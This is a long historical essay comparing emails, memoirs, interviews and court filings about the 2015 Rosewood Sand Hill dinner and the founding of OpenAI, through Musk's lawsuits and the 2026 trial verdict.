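# The 2015 Rosewood Sand Hill dinner and the founding of OpenAI

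## What the documents of 2015 show

In the summer of 2015, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others had dinner at the Rosewood Sand Hill, a hotel in Menlo Park, California, and talked about starting an artificial intelligence laboratory to counter Google. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, launched that December. Many histories trace it to this dinner, which "led to the creation of a startup called OpenAI", according to a New York Times account carried by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023). Musk, who sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, instead traces its start to his emails with Altman.

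A lot of money has depended on the difference. Musk's second lawsuit went to trial in 2026, when OpenAI was worth $852 billion according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and the judge dismissed his claims. Most people who have described the founding since 2024 have therefore had a reason to favor one side. Documents from 2015 avoid that problem, but they cover only what people happened to write down, and the two sides in the lawsuit chose most of what is now public.

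### The four founders and Google

In mid-2015 Altman ran Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley startup investor and training programme. Musk was chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Brockman had recently left his job as chief technology officer of Stripe, a digital payments company. Sutskever, who would direct the new lab's research, was still a research scientist at Google, the company the lab was meant to counter. Fortune (2023) credits Musk with persuading him to leave.

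The worry about Google was largely about DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, a former video-game designer, had co-founded it to build computers that could learn to think like humans. He and Musk met at a conference in 2012, according to *The control key* (2023), an article in TIME, and Hassabis then visited Musk's rocket factory. Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a world war or an asteroid wrecked the Earth. Hassabis told him to add artificial intelligence to his list of threats.

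Musk put his objection to DeepMind in writing several times. In November 2015 he described its approach as "one-ring-to-rule-them-all", and in February 2016 he told Brockman that the lab was causing him "extreme mental stress". He feared that a very powerful technology would have a single owner. In his 2015 emails, Altman said he wanted someone other than Google to develop the technology first and thought a "distributed version of the future" was the safest one, but he did not say what he expected Google to do wrong.

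Musk also quarreled with Larry Page, Google's co-founder and once a close friend. Musk has since said that Page did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reports that the two men fell out soon after a party in the summer of 2015, and that the dinner took place a few weeks later. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates their argument to 2013. If the 2015 date is right, the falling-out cannot have prompted the plan for a lab, because Altman had already proposed one in May.

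### The emails of May and June

The founders' emails came out in stages. Brockman, Sutskever and colleagues (2024) published a first batch on OpenAI's website in March 2024, in reply to Musk's first lawsuit. OpenAI (2024) added more that December, and others became public through the litigation. The online compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges them in order.

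The earliest document about a lab is an email Altman sent to Musk at 9:10 pm on Monday 25 May 2015, with the subject line "question". Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", a reference to the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

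Altman already had a rough design for the project. He thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field. The technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit", and the people building it would earn what a successful startup pays. The project would comply with and actively support all regulation.

Musk answered two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation". Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a separate transcription, gives the same wording and time. The reply did not commit Musk to anything. As far as the documents show, the idea, the choice of rival and the non-profit form were all Altman's at this point, and he had his own organisation in mind to run it.

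A month later he sent a proper proposal. The email of 24 June has five points:

- **Mission.** The lab would "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". General AI here means what people now call artificial general intelligence, or AGI: a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do.
- **Team.** It would start with seven to ten people, in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View, and grow from there.
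- **Governance.** Altman proposed five overseers: himself, Musk, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was unclear what that required, the five would decide.
- **Musk's part.** Altman asked whether Musk would do more than help govern, perhaps by visiting once a month to talk about progress. Public support alone would still help with recruiting.
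- **Regulation.** The two had evidently discussed a public letter calling for rules on AI. Altman suggested holding it until the lab was under way, and offered to leave Musk's name off.

The governance point also covered pay. Researchers would get a competitive salary plus equity in Y Combinator, so their financial gains would not depend on what they built. Altman thought this would remove some of the conflict between making money and doing right. He expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Someone would eventually run the team, but that person probably should not sit on the governing board.

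Musk replied that night, at 11:05: "Agree on all".

That is a short answer to a long email, so it is hard to know how much weight to put on each part. Musk was accepting a mission, a foundation and a board, but also an arrangement under which he might do no more than lend his name. The proposal gives no budget or name for the lab. Nothing in the exchange suggests that Altman had asked Gates, Omidyar or Moskovitz, who may not have known about the proposal. The exchange does not mention Brockman or Sutskever.

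### Money, control and a name

The compilation has nothing between 24 June and 20 November. One exhibit from the 2026 trial dates from this gap, an October exchange listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). According to The Verge's summary, Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk and asked about a further $30 million over five years. Gates had still not committed to donating, though Altman hoped to have him "locked down next week". Altman doubted that Mark Zuckerberg would give anything, since Facebook had its own AI lab.

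Altman also proposed a "Safety Board", with himself and Musk as its first members, to act as a "second key" before the lab released anything dangerous. Musk wanted to discuss control before money. He wrote that governance was "critical" because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

By 20 November the lab had a provisional name, YC AI. Altman told Musk that it would be a non-profit registered in Delaware. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board, and two outsiders would join later. The bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule.

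Musk disliked the plan. He wanted the lab to be independent of Y Combinator, with its support, and "not what sounds like a subsidiary". He also thought that paying people a non-profit salary plus Y Combinator stock muddied their incentives, although that was the pay scheme he had agreed to in June. "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit," he wrote, a C corp being an ordinary American company with shareholders. (The exchange survives in two copies that time Altman's email an hour apart, presumably because of a time-zone setting.)

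The next day Sutskever texted Brockman about working with Musk, who might spend half a day a week with them. Sutskever worried that the place could become very stressful and added that this would be hard to stop "since he'll be bankrolling it", as Lopatto and Lawler (2026) reported from the trial. The texts apparently come from the day before they had dinner with Musk in Woodside, near Menlo Park. By the time of that November dinner, which is easy to confuse with the one at the Rosewood, the lab had a draft board and was sending out job offers.

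On 22 November, after a phone call with Musk, Brockman sent him drafts of the launch announcement and the offer letter, which offered a salary of $175,000. Brockman hoped the lab would enter the field as "a neutral group" and shift the discussion toward humanity winning rather than any one company. Musk replied within two hours that they should announce $1 billion, because $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

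Musk opened another exchange with Altman that month by praising a "great call with Greg". This was probably the same call, though The Verge doesn't give the day of the exchange. Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", named after the section of the American tax code that covers charities. If this exchange came after the earlier one, he had moved from a company with a non-profit alongside it to a plain non-profit in about two days. He expected the non-profit to eventually bring in more than it spent and add the surplus to its reserves. He offered data from Tesla's sensors, and accepted that he would have to "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement", which he thought would shock people.

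Musk proposed the name Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind. Altman suggested Axon, or something related to the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Musk liked the Turing idea but wanted to avoid any association with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, because that sounded too much like replacing humans. The name OpenAI first appears in the compilation on 8 December, already in use, with no indication of who thought of it.

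### Incorporation and launch

On the morning of 8 December Musk sent Altman a draft of the announcement's opening paragraphs. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he wrote, adding that he was not sure Brockman understood this. Altman sent back a revision about an hour later. Both versions described a non-profit with no obligation to make a financial return and warned recruits that the pay was low. According to The Verge, the founders filed OpenAI's articles of incorporation the same day, three days before the public announcement.

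At 11:30 a.m. on 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole OpenAI team, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever, the research director, had given "a solid yes". At 12:15 Altman reported that Sutskever had just given his word. The announcement was due out at 1:30.

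OpenAI (2015) introduced itself that afternoon as a non-profit research company that would work to benefit "humanity as a whole". Altman and Musk were co-chairs, Sutskever was research director and Brockman was chief technology officer. The announcement lists seven other founding members: Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Pamela Vagata and Wojciech Zaremba. The donors were Altman, Brockman, Musk, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research. Fortune (2015) named most of them the same day.

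Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz, the outsiders in Altman's June plan, are not among the donors. The donors had together committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

Even this public text exists in two versions. On OpenAI's website, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted on launch day, reproduces the text with the phrase ending "as is possible safely". The same-day copy is the better guide to what the founders released, and the word "safely" affects how much openness they promised.

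### The search for the dinner

Neither the email compilation nor The Verge's list of exhibits includes an invitation, calendar entry or follow-up note for the Rosewood dinner, and neither gives its date or the guests' names.

The trial was a reasonable place to look because the judge, in *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026), told the lawyers to make every admitted exhibit public by three o'clock each day. But The Verge's list of exhibits stops on 1 May, in the first week of the three-week trial, and covers only what the lawyers chose to put before the jury. Neither side had much need to prove that the dinner took place. Altman may also have invited his guests by text or telephone. Brockman has kept a journal since 2010 and may have written about the evening, but the list includes no journal entry from 2015.

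The missing paperwork is therefore weak evidence that the dinner didn't happen, and Brockman described the dinner under oath in 2026. But without records, the date, the guest list and the conversation are known only from people's memories.

The plan for a lab predates the dinner. Altman had proposed a non-profit rival to Google by 25 May, and by 24 June Musk had agreed in writing to a mission, a first team and a governance structure for the lab. Brockman and Sutskever joined the project at some point in the next five months.

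## The dinner as told by participants and journalists

By the end of June 2015, Altman and Musk had agreed on a laboratory but had nobody to work in it. The lack of staff is the best argument for starting the story at the Rosewood dinner, where Brockman and Sutskever sat at the same table as Altman and Musk. Brockman began recruiting soon afterwards. He also wrote about the evening years before Musk sued anyone over OpenAI.

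### Brockman's two beginnings

Brockman described the dinner in "#define CTO OpenAI", a post on his personal blog from around the start of 2017. "In August 2015, OpenAI was just an idea articulated over a dinner," he wrote, and he listed the guests as Musk, Altman, Sutskever, himself and "a handful of others". Everyone had come with ideas, but Musk and Altman had a "crisp vision" of a project that would build safe AI for the benefit of humanity. Brockman wanted to help in any way he could, and he and Altman then started putting a team together.

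Brockman's account is the best single piece of evidence for the dinner, because he was there and wrote about it within about a year and a half. Musk was still co-chair of the lab then, which gave Brockman some reason to be generous about Musk's vision, but that can't be why he dated the dinner to August or wrote that Sutskever attended.

Musk's position at the lab would explain neither detail. The emails of May and June also bear out the part about a crisp vision.

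In the same post, Brockman wrote that after the dinner he and Altman were still missing "a core ingredient", an AI "technical visionary". So Sutskever, who attended the dinner and later became research director, had presumably not yet agreed to join.

In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman instead described "the start" as a conversation with Altman when he was preparing to leave Stripe, where he had been running a weekly reading group on the long-term safety of AI. Patrick Collison, Stripe's co-founder, had told him to talk to Altman first, half hoping that Altman would persuade him to stay. Three minutes into the conversation, Altman could see that Brockman was leaving and asked what he would do next. Brockman said he was thinking about something in AI, and Altman said he was too.

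Brockman mentions neither the dinner nor Musk in that answer. Musk had sued him by then, so the omission was convenient, but the answer was also short, and the interviewer said the question could fill an hour. It is easy to believe that the meeting took place. It came before Brockman left Stripe, and therefore before the dinner, so he probably arrived at the Rosewood already hoping to work on AI with Altman.

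Another Brockman interview, consulted here only through a machine-written summary by Summify, covers the worry about DeepMind's lead. He and Altman saw how hard it would be to start a lab in a field with such a strong incumbent, but found no definitive reason it was impossible. The summary places this discussion in the two men's early conversations rather than at the dinner.

### Altman's many dinners

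Altman has given the dinner less importance than the people who write about him have. In Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer asked him about the "famous dinner" with Musk at the Rosewood. Altman confirmed that it was "very much a dinner about AI", but complained that one moment "gets mythologized forever" when there had been many dinners that summer, "including many with Elon". He said that a lot of people had come to this one, and that he did not know why the story had focused on it.

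Musk was suing Altman at the time, which is a reason for caution about Altman's answer. Still, it is hard to see what Altman gained from it, since more dinners with Musk would give Musk a larger part in the founding.

Altman traced OpenAI to his work at Y Combinator. After taking over there, he wanted to fund difficult technologies, including fusion and supersonic aircraft, and he looked for AGI projects to support. He found only one or two apart from DeepMind. He said OpenAI began as one of six Y Combinator research projects and gradually took up more of his time, and he did not date its founding to a single night.

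Altman's memory also has gaps. In May 2015 he told Musk that a non-profit would let the technology belong to the world. Ten years later, when Musk was suing over the lab's change of structure, Altman was asked why OpenAI had been a non-profit. He did not mention that reason, and said the founders had expected to run a research lab and publish papers, with no plan for a product. Both reasons may have been real. Brockman told Stratechery that Altman proposed the non-profit, which matches the emails and means that the guests at the Rosewood did not come up with the idea.

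### Musk's version

Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk gives him the leading role. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract published in TIME, describes how Musk tried and failed to stop Google from buying DeepMind. Larry Page then agreed to set up a safety council with Musk as a member. It met once, at SpaceX, and attendees included Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, and Reid Hoffman, who later donated to OpenAI. Musk decided the council was worthless and began hosting his own dinners on how to counter Google and make AI safe.

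In May 2015 Musk also met President Obama alone and argued for AI regulation. He came away thinking that Obama understood the danger but would not act on it. Isaacson writes that Musk "then turned to Sam Altman", and that the two decided at "a small dinner in Palo Alto" to found a non-profit lab.

Isaacson also reports that the diners discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They preferred many, because competing systems could act as checks on one another. This was why Musk wanted to publish the lab's source code, so that many people could build on it. He wanted something like Linux, the free operating system that no single company controls.

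That discussion sounds plausible, since Altman had already written emails in favor of spreading the technology widely. But in both his June proposal and his November plan, he was more cautious about publishing everything.

Other parts of the story fit the documents less well. Isaacson says the two men named the lab OpenAI. If he means they did so at the dinner, he is almost certainly wrong, because they were still considering other names in November. The first written proposal also came from Altman, who emailed it to Musk the same month as the Obama meeting.

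Of the people at the dinner, Isaacson quotes only Musk about the decision. By 2023, according to Isaacson, Musk resented being left out of OpenAI after founding and funding it. The extract is good evidence of how Musk remembered the evening eight years later, but weaker evidence of what the others agreed to.

### How the story grew

Later writers describe the dinner as more decisive than the guests did. Big Think calls the Rosewood the place "where the idea for OpenAI was hatched", which the emails rule out. It gives the same order of events as the earlier New York Times account, with Musk falling out with Page a few weeks before the dinner, so it may not be an independent source.

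Index.vn's *From ally to rival* dates the dinner to late 2015 and states, "That night, OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit organization". The founders did not file the articles of incorporation until 8 December.

When later accounts repeat an earlier one, one person's memory can also look like several people's. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) covers the safety council, Musk's dinner series and the Obama meeting in the same order as Isaacson, and gives Musk's verdict on the council in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent support.

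Two books draw on much wider reporting. Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, had direct access to many of the people in his 2021 history of the field, according to Prometheus Root's summary of the book, *Genius Makers*. Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman draws on more than 250 interviews, according to Prometheus Root's *The Optimist*. Reporting on that scale can catch one person's mistakes. But any writer depends on the few people who were at a private dinner to know what was said there, and by 2025 several of them were in litigation.

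Not every account starts with a dinner. The description of *The Founding of OpenAI*, an interview with Hagey on Audioboom, dates the founding to January 2016, with the team working from Brockman's apartment. OpenAI had already launched publicly by then, so the date makes sense only if "founding" means the start of daily work.

### Where the accounts differ

| Account | When | Where | Guests | Result |
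|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, about 2017 | August 2015 | – | Musk, Altman, Sutskever, Brockman and "a handful of others" | An idea, then recruiting |
| Isaacson, 2023 | After the Obama meeting in May 2015 | Palo Alto | Musk and Altman | A decision to found the lab |
| Altman in Stratechery, 2025 | Summer 2015 | The Rosewood, in the interviewer's question | Musk and "a lot of people" | A discussion of AI |
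| Big Think | Summer 2015 | The Rosewood | Musk, Altman "and the others" | The idea for OpenAI |

August is the best-supported month for the dinner, but the evidence comes mainly from Brockman. He described what OpenAI was in August, so the dinner could have been held at the end of July. Late 2015 would have been too late for the recruiting that followed.

The Rosewood is in Menlo Park, close to the Palo Alto border, and people often call the whole area Palo Alto, so the disagreement over place may be trivial. But Isaacson names no hotel and calls the dinner small, while Altman remembers a crowd. There were many dinners that summer, so Isaacson may be describing a different one, or Musk may have combined several.

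Only Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever can be placed at the dinner with confidence. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano are obvious candidates for the other guests, because all three were AI researchers who later worked at OpenAI. Neither Brockman's list nor Altman's answer includes them. None of the three was among the founding members announced in December, and Amodei joined in 2016, according to R&D World. That doesn't rule them out, because a researcher could easily have attended the dinner without leaving his job.

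It is also unclear who called the meeting. I think the circumstances favor Altman, though Musk is a reasonable guess because he was hosting dinners on the subject.

 He had written the proposal, he already knew that Brockman wanted to work on AI, and he had gone after Sutskever himself.

Brockman seems to have been the only guest who started work as a result of the dinner. In October, Musk was still asking for terms on control before he would discuss money. Sutskever gave his final answer on the day of the launch.

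### Altman's dinner with Sutskever

Altman has described a separate dinner with Sutskever that is easy to confuse with the Rosewood dinner. Dyos (2025) retells the story in *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder*, drawing on an interview Altman gave to Bloomberg. People kept recommending Sutskever, who had helped create AlexNet, a program that recognized objects in pictures far better than earlier ones. Altman "stalked" him at a conference, caught him in a hallway and pitched his idea. They agreed to have dinner, and Dyos traces the beginnings of the non-profit's structure to that meal.

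The Rosewood dinner and this one appear to be separate events. This one followed an approach to Sutskever at a conference, and Musk has no part in it. None of the accounts of the Rosewood dinner includes the hallway encounter or the pitch. The confusion is more likely to be about the dinners' roles, because writers have described each as the one where OpenAI began.

The date is less certain. Dyos puts the approach to Sutskever in 2014, apparently because Altman told Bloomberg how far outside the mainstream AGI was that year. Altman also recalled that people were afraid to talk to him because he was saying he wanted to start an AGI project. If he has the year right, he was talking about a lab months before he emailed Musk, and Sutskever had heard the pitch before the Rosewood dinner. But Altman was speaking a decade later, and in his May 2015 email he still treated the project as an open question.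 The private dinner could also have taken place in 2015, before or after the larger one.

### The Napa offsite

That autumn, Brockman took the researchers he wanted to recruit to the Napa Valley for a one-day offsite. According to Summify, they had no formal offers yet, and the lab had no official structure. Brockman was trying to overcome what he called a "symmetry problem", presumably that each researcher wanted to know who else was joining before saying yes. The offsite must have taken place before late November, when the lab was preparing its offer letters.

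The offsite also has a claim to be the founding event. Nobody credits the Rosewood dinner with a research plan, but according to Farnam Street's notes to a 2026 podcast interview (*Greg Brockman*), the offsite produced the three-step technical plan that OpenAI has followed for a decade.

Altman remembers OpenAI's early years as much less orderly. He told Stratechery that it felt like an academic lab "lost in the wilderness trying to figure out what to do". According to Big Think, the team tried video games, as DeepMind already had, and spent too long on a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. The plan from Napa may have been broad enough to cover all this work, and it may look clearer to Brockman now than it did to the researchers in 2015.

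## The founding as told in Musk's lawsuits and at trial

Musk has sued over OpenAI twice, and his original complaint in each case leaves the Rosewood dinner out of its account of the founding. He filed the state complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 February 2024, later dropped that case, and filed the federal complaint in the Northern District of California on 5 August 2024. OpenAI's lawyers described the dinner in their April 2025 reply.

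Lawyers write a complaint to support particular claims, so Musk's silence about the dinner is better evidence of what his lawyers thought would help him than of whether he denied the dinner or had forgotten it.

### The state complaint

*Complaint* (Musk, 2024) begins the story with Musk's 2012 conversation with Hassabis. When Musk learned at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy it themselves and spent an hour on the phone trying to talk Hassabis out of the sale. After they failed, Musk began "hosting his own series of dinner discussions on ways to counter Google".

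Those words are in quotation marks in the complaint, and they closely follow Isaacson's biography, which relies heavily on Musk. The complaint therefore adds little independent support for the dinner series. If Musk's lawyers took the phrase from the book, they probably also knew about the Palo Alto dinner Isaacson describes and chose to leave it out.

In March 2015, Altman asked Musk about drafting an open letter to the US government on AI. They began approaching possible signatories, and by April Hassabis had heard about the letter from several people. When Altman emailed Musk on 25 May, they had already been working together on AI for about two months.

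The rest of the account follows the emails. Altman proposed a lab in May, Musk agreed to the plan on 24 June, and "soon thereafter" Altman began recruiting people, including Brockman. In November Altman put Brockman in touch with Musk by email, and Musk told Brockman that he would contribute money. Musk described no meeting between June and November.

Brockman wrote on his blog that he and Musk were at dinner together in August, though this account gives the impression that they first met in November. The two accounts are compatible, because Musk did not claim that the November email was their first contact. Brockman could easily have met him at a crowded dinner in the summer and had no reason to write to him until there were offer letters to discuss.

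Musk also said he came up with the name, which he gave as "Open AI Institute", or simply OpenAI. The published emails don't settle whether he did.

The state case rested on the Founding Agreement, Musk's name for a promise that the lab would stay non-profit and open. Musk pieced it together from the emails and from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which he said "memorialized" it. He, Altman and Brockman had not signed it as a document. Under the certificate, the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". The commitment to openness is looser. OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and "when applicable" leaves much to the judgment of whoever runs the lab. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's lawyers called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent" in their first reply.

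### From broken promise to fraud

The federal complaint covers the same events in almost the same order and again omits the dinner, but Musk portrayed Altman very differently. In February 2024 he wrote that Altman "appeared to share" his concerns about AI. In August, in a second *Complaint*, Musk (2024) accused Altman of having "feigned altruism" to get free start-up money and help with recruiting scientists, and called the non-profit "the hook for Altman's long con". In this version, Altman was "testing the waters" with the open letter and "wooing" Musk with the June proposal, and Brockman "helped him seal the deal".

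OpenAI's lawyers pointed out in their motion to dismiss that Musk now gave the Founding Agreement less prominence. They wrote that its "carcass" was now "lowercased and shunted to the back of the complaint". Fortune (2024), which quoted the motion, predicted that Musk would struggle to prove that anyone had planned to defraud him in 2015.

The emails can't prove that Altman and Brockman were deceiving Musk in 2015. They show Altman making an attractive offer to a rich man who was worried about Google, and an honest founder might have written the same words. The most damaging document about honesty comes from 2017, when the founders were arguing over whether to set up a for-profit company. According to Local News Matters, Brockman wrote in his journal that Musk would "correctly" be able to say "we weren't honest with him in the end". The entry reflects badly on Brockman, but it concerns the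 2017 dispute. In August of that year he was still weighing a non-profit against a company, which would be odd if he and Altman had been deceiving Musk since 2015.

Musk also changed the date he gave for his own commitment. In the federal complaint, he said he agreed in November 2015 to provide money on condition that the lab would be a non-profit. But that same month he told Altman that an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it would probably be better. He changed the month to June in his first amended complaint and kept June in *Second Amended Complaint* (Musk, 2025).

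The June date also has problems. The published emails from that month contain no promise of money from Musk, and in October he still wanted to settle control before discussing money. The amended account also leaves only six days after Altman sends his proposal on 24 June for him to recruit Brockman, who helps to secure the deal, and for Musk to agree.

### The dinner in OpenAI's reply

On 9 April 2025 OpenAI answered the first amended complaint and countersued. OpenAI (2025) dated the dinner to July 2015 but did not name the hotel. In its account, Musk ate with Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and others, and they discussed whether a new AGI project could catch up with DeepMind and stay competitive. "Immediately following" the dinner, Altman and Brockman decided to go ahead and began recruiting.

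This matches Brockman's blog post apart from the month. The filing is probably not independent of his memory, since the same lawyers represented him.

The account also suits OpenAI. In this version, Altman discusses the idea with Brockman before taking it to Musk, and Altman and Brockman decide to go ahead. Musk asks for a bigger part only later, after meeting the people they hoped to hire. Musk had claimed that Altman recruited Brockman after the June agreement. OpenAI denied this and said that Altman and Brockman "decided together to start OpenAI". Brockman's talk with Altman while leaving Stripe gives that some support, but it doesn't show that they already had a plan for a lab, only that both were thinking about AI.

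OpenAI's lawyers were careless in places. They attributed the mission of creating "the first general AI" to Altman's May proposal, but those words come from his email of 24 June. They also admitted that Musk made funding commitments to OpenAI in June 2015, almost six months before it existed as a corporation. Both sides therefore agreed on a June commitment that does not appear in the published emails.

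The lawyers also wrote that they did not know enough to confirm that Musk had hosted dinners about countering Google. Defendants often answer this way, so this answer is only weak evidence that they didn't regard the July dinner as one of Musk's.

| Court filing | How Brockman joined | When Musk promised money | The dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| State complaint, February 2024 | Altman approached him after 24 June | November 2015 | Not in the founding story |
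| Federal complaint, August 2024 | Altman recruited him after 24 June | November 2015 | Not in the founding story |
| OpenAI's reply, April 2025 | He discussed the idea with Altman before Musk heard it | June 2015 | July 2015 |
| Second amended complaint, May 2025 | Altman recruited him after 24 June | June 2015 | Not in the founding story |

### Why the starting point mattered

To enforce a promise, a plaintiff has to prove what the promise was, and a written proposal with a written reply is a good way to do that. Altman's June email looks a lot like an offer, and "Agree on all" looks a lot like an acceptance. A contract also needs consideration, which means that each side gives something in return. In the state complaint Musk argued that he had given his support, his recruiting and his money, which he put at more than $44 million. (Reports from the trial put his donations at about $38 million.)

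The dinner was much less useful to Musk than the June exchange. Nobody is known to have written down what the guests said, and the other known witnesses were two defendants and Sutskever. OpenAI's version of the evening would also have hurt Musk's case, which gave him reason to leave the dinner out and OpenAI good reason to bring it up. If the guests were still asking in July whether the project was feasible, the June exchange looks more like an early outline than an agreement.

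The June email also had weaknesses as a contract. Musk's lawyers quoted what Altman wrote about safety and the good of the world, but left out that he expected discussions about which work to publish to continue. OpenAI's lawyers quoted the omitted line. They also cited a January 2016 exchange in which Sutskever proposed becoming less open as the lab got closer to building AI and said it was "totally OK to not share science", and Musk agreed. By then the founders had also abandoned much of the June plan, including the five overseers Altman had proposed.

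Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's claim for breach of an express contract, one whose terms the parties have put into words, and did not let him rewrite the claim. Musk acknowledged this in May 2025, a year before the trial. The June exchange supported this claim better than it supported his others.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

At trial, Musk gave a different account of why OpenAI was founded. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he testified on 28 April 2026, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. A "speciesist", as the word is usually spelled, favors his own species, here humans over intelligent machines. Page had predicted that AI would bring utopia. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported that Musk traced the founding to this conversation.

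Roytburg dates the conversation to 2015. In the state complaint, Musk dated it to 2013 and quoted his reply to Page as "Well, yes, I am pro-human." Isaacson also dates it to 2013, but he and Musk's lawyers probably both relied on Musk. The New York Times account and the book excerpt at Big Think date it to the summer of 2015.

Musk wrote in the state complaint that he frequently raised the dangers of AI with Page, and he gave the 2013 exchange as one example. The insult could have come up again in a second argument two years later, or someone may have the year wrong.

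A quarrel in the summer of 2015 could not have prompted Altman's proposal, which he made in May. It might have made Musk more eager to help, though he was still cautious in October.

A quarrel in 2013 fits better. Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind around then, and he would have had a reason to say yes when Altman wrote to him. But even an insult in 2013 explains only why Musk joined. Altman had his own worries, and in February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line that Musk's lawyers quoted in the state complaint.

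Musk's testimony also doesn't fit well with the federal complaint, in which Altman had to court him. Musk had been trying to counter Google since 2013, so he probably didn't need much persuading.

### What the founders said under oath

Brockman appears to be the only one of the four founders who described the dinner under oath. Musk's lawyers called him as a witness on 4 May 2026, which let OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy take him through OpenAI's version of events during Musk's case, Piedmont Exedra explained. According to Lopatto and Lawler, Brockman testified that the dinner was in Menlo Park, the subject was AGI, and Musk arrived an hour late. Brockman said he got a ride home with Altman afterwards.

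Brockman had a lot of money at stake, since he agreed in court that his share of OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion. The detail that Musk was late helped Brockman's side by making Musk look less important. But nothing else in the account helps either side much, and the account agrees with what Brockman wrote years before the lawsuits.

Musk arrived an hour late, which is unusual for a host and is another reason to think that Altman called the meeting. Altman and Brockman's ride home fits OpenAI's claim that they decided to go ahead immediately after the dinner. They may have made the decision in the car rather than at the table.

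Musk's reported testimony about the founding centers on Page. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, challenged another part of Musk's account by asking whether anyone else had ever claimed that his meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. The question isn't evidence, but it was fair, because both complaints and Isaacson's book describe the meeting and all three seem to rely on Musk for its subject. PBS News' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers also questioned Musk about his 2015 emails on the lab's corporate structure. OpenAI denied having promised to stay a non-profit forever.

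Press coverage of Altman and Sutskever was mostly about later disputes. According to Fortune (2026), Altman portrayed Musk as bent on control, while Sutskever spoke of his early admiration for Musk and confirmed that he had written a 2023 memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. That memo takes up much of the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* from October 2025. Reporters covered only part of the three-week trial, so lawyers may have asked either man about the dinner without it being reported.

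Musk and Brockman contradicted each other about how Sutskever was recruited. In the state complaint, Musk wrote that his own call on launch day persuaded Sutskever to join, and at trial he claimed a central role in recruiting him. Brockman testified that Sutskever kept committing to leave Google and then wavering, before finally telling Brockman yes by text message, Local News Matters reported. The launch-day emails fit Brockman's account slightly better, because Altman had to tell Musk that Sutskever had given his word, which Musk would already have known if his call had produced the answer. But Musk could have called first and Sutskever decided a few minutes later, so both men may be describing events from the same hour.

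### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, did not have to follow its verdict, but she adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU reported. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk happened before a cut-off date for each claim. The American Bazaar gives the dates as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. The first two fall exactly three and two years before Musk filed the federal complaint, and the third presumably applies to a claim he added later. The jurors could decide whether Musk had sued too late without deciding what Altman had promised in 2015 or whether he meant it. The verdict form shows that they answered only the questions about timing, according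 to The Decoder (2026).

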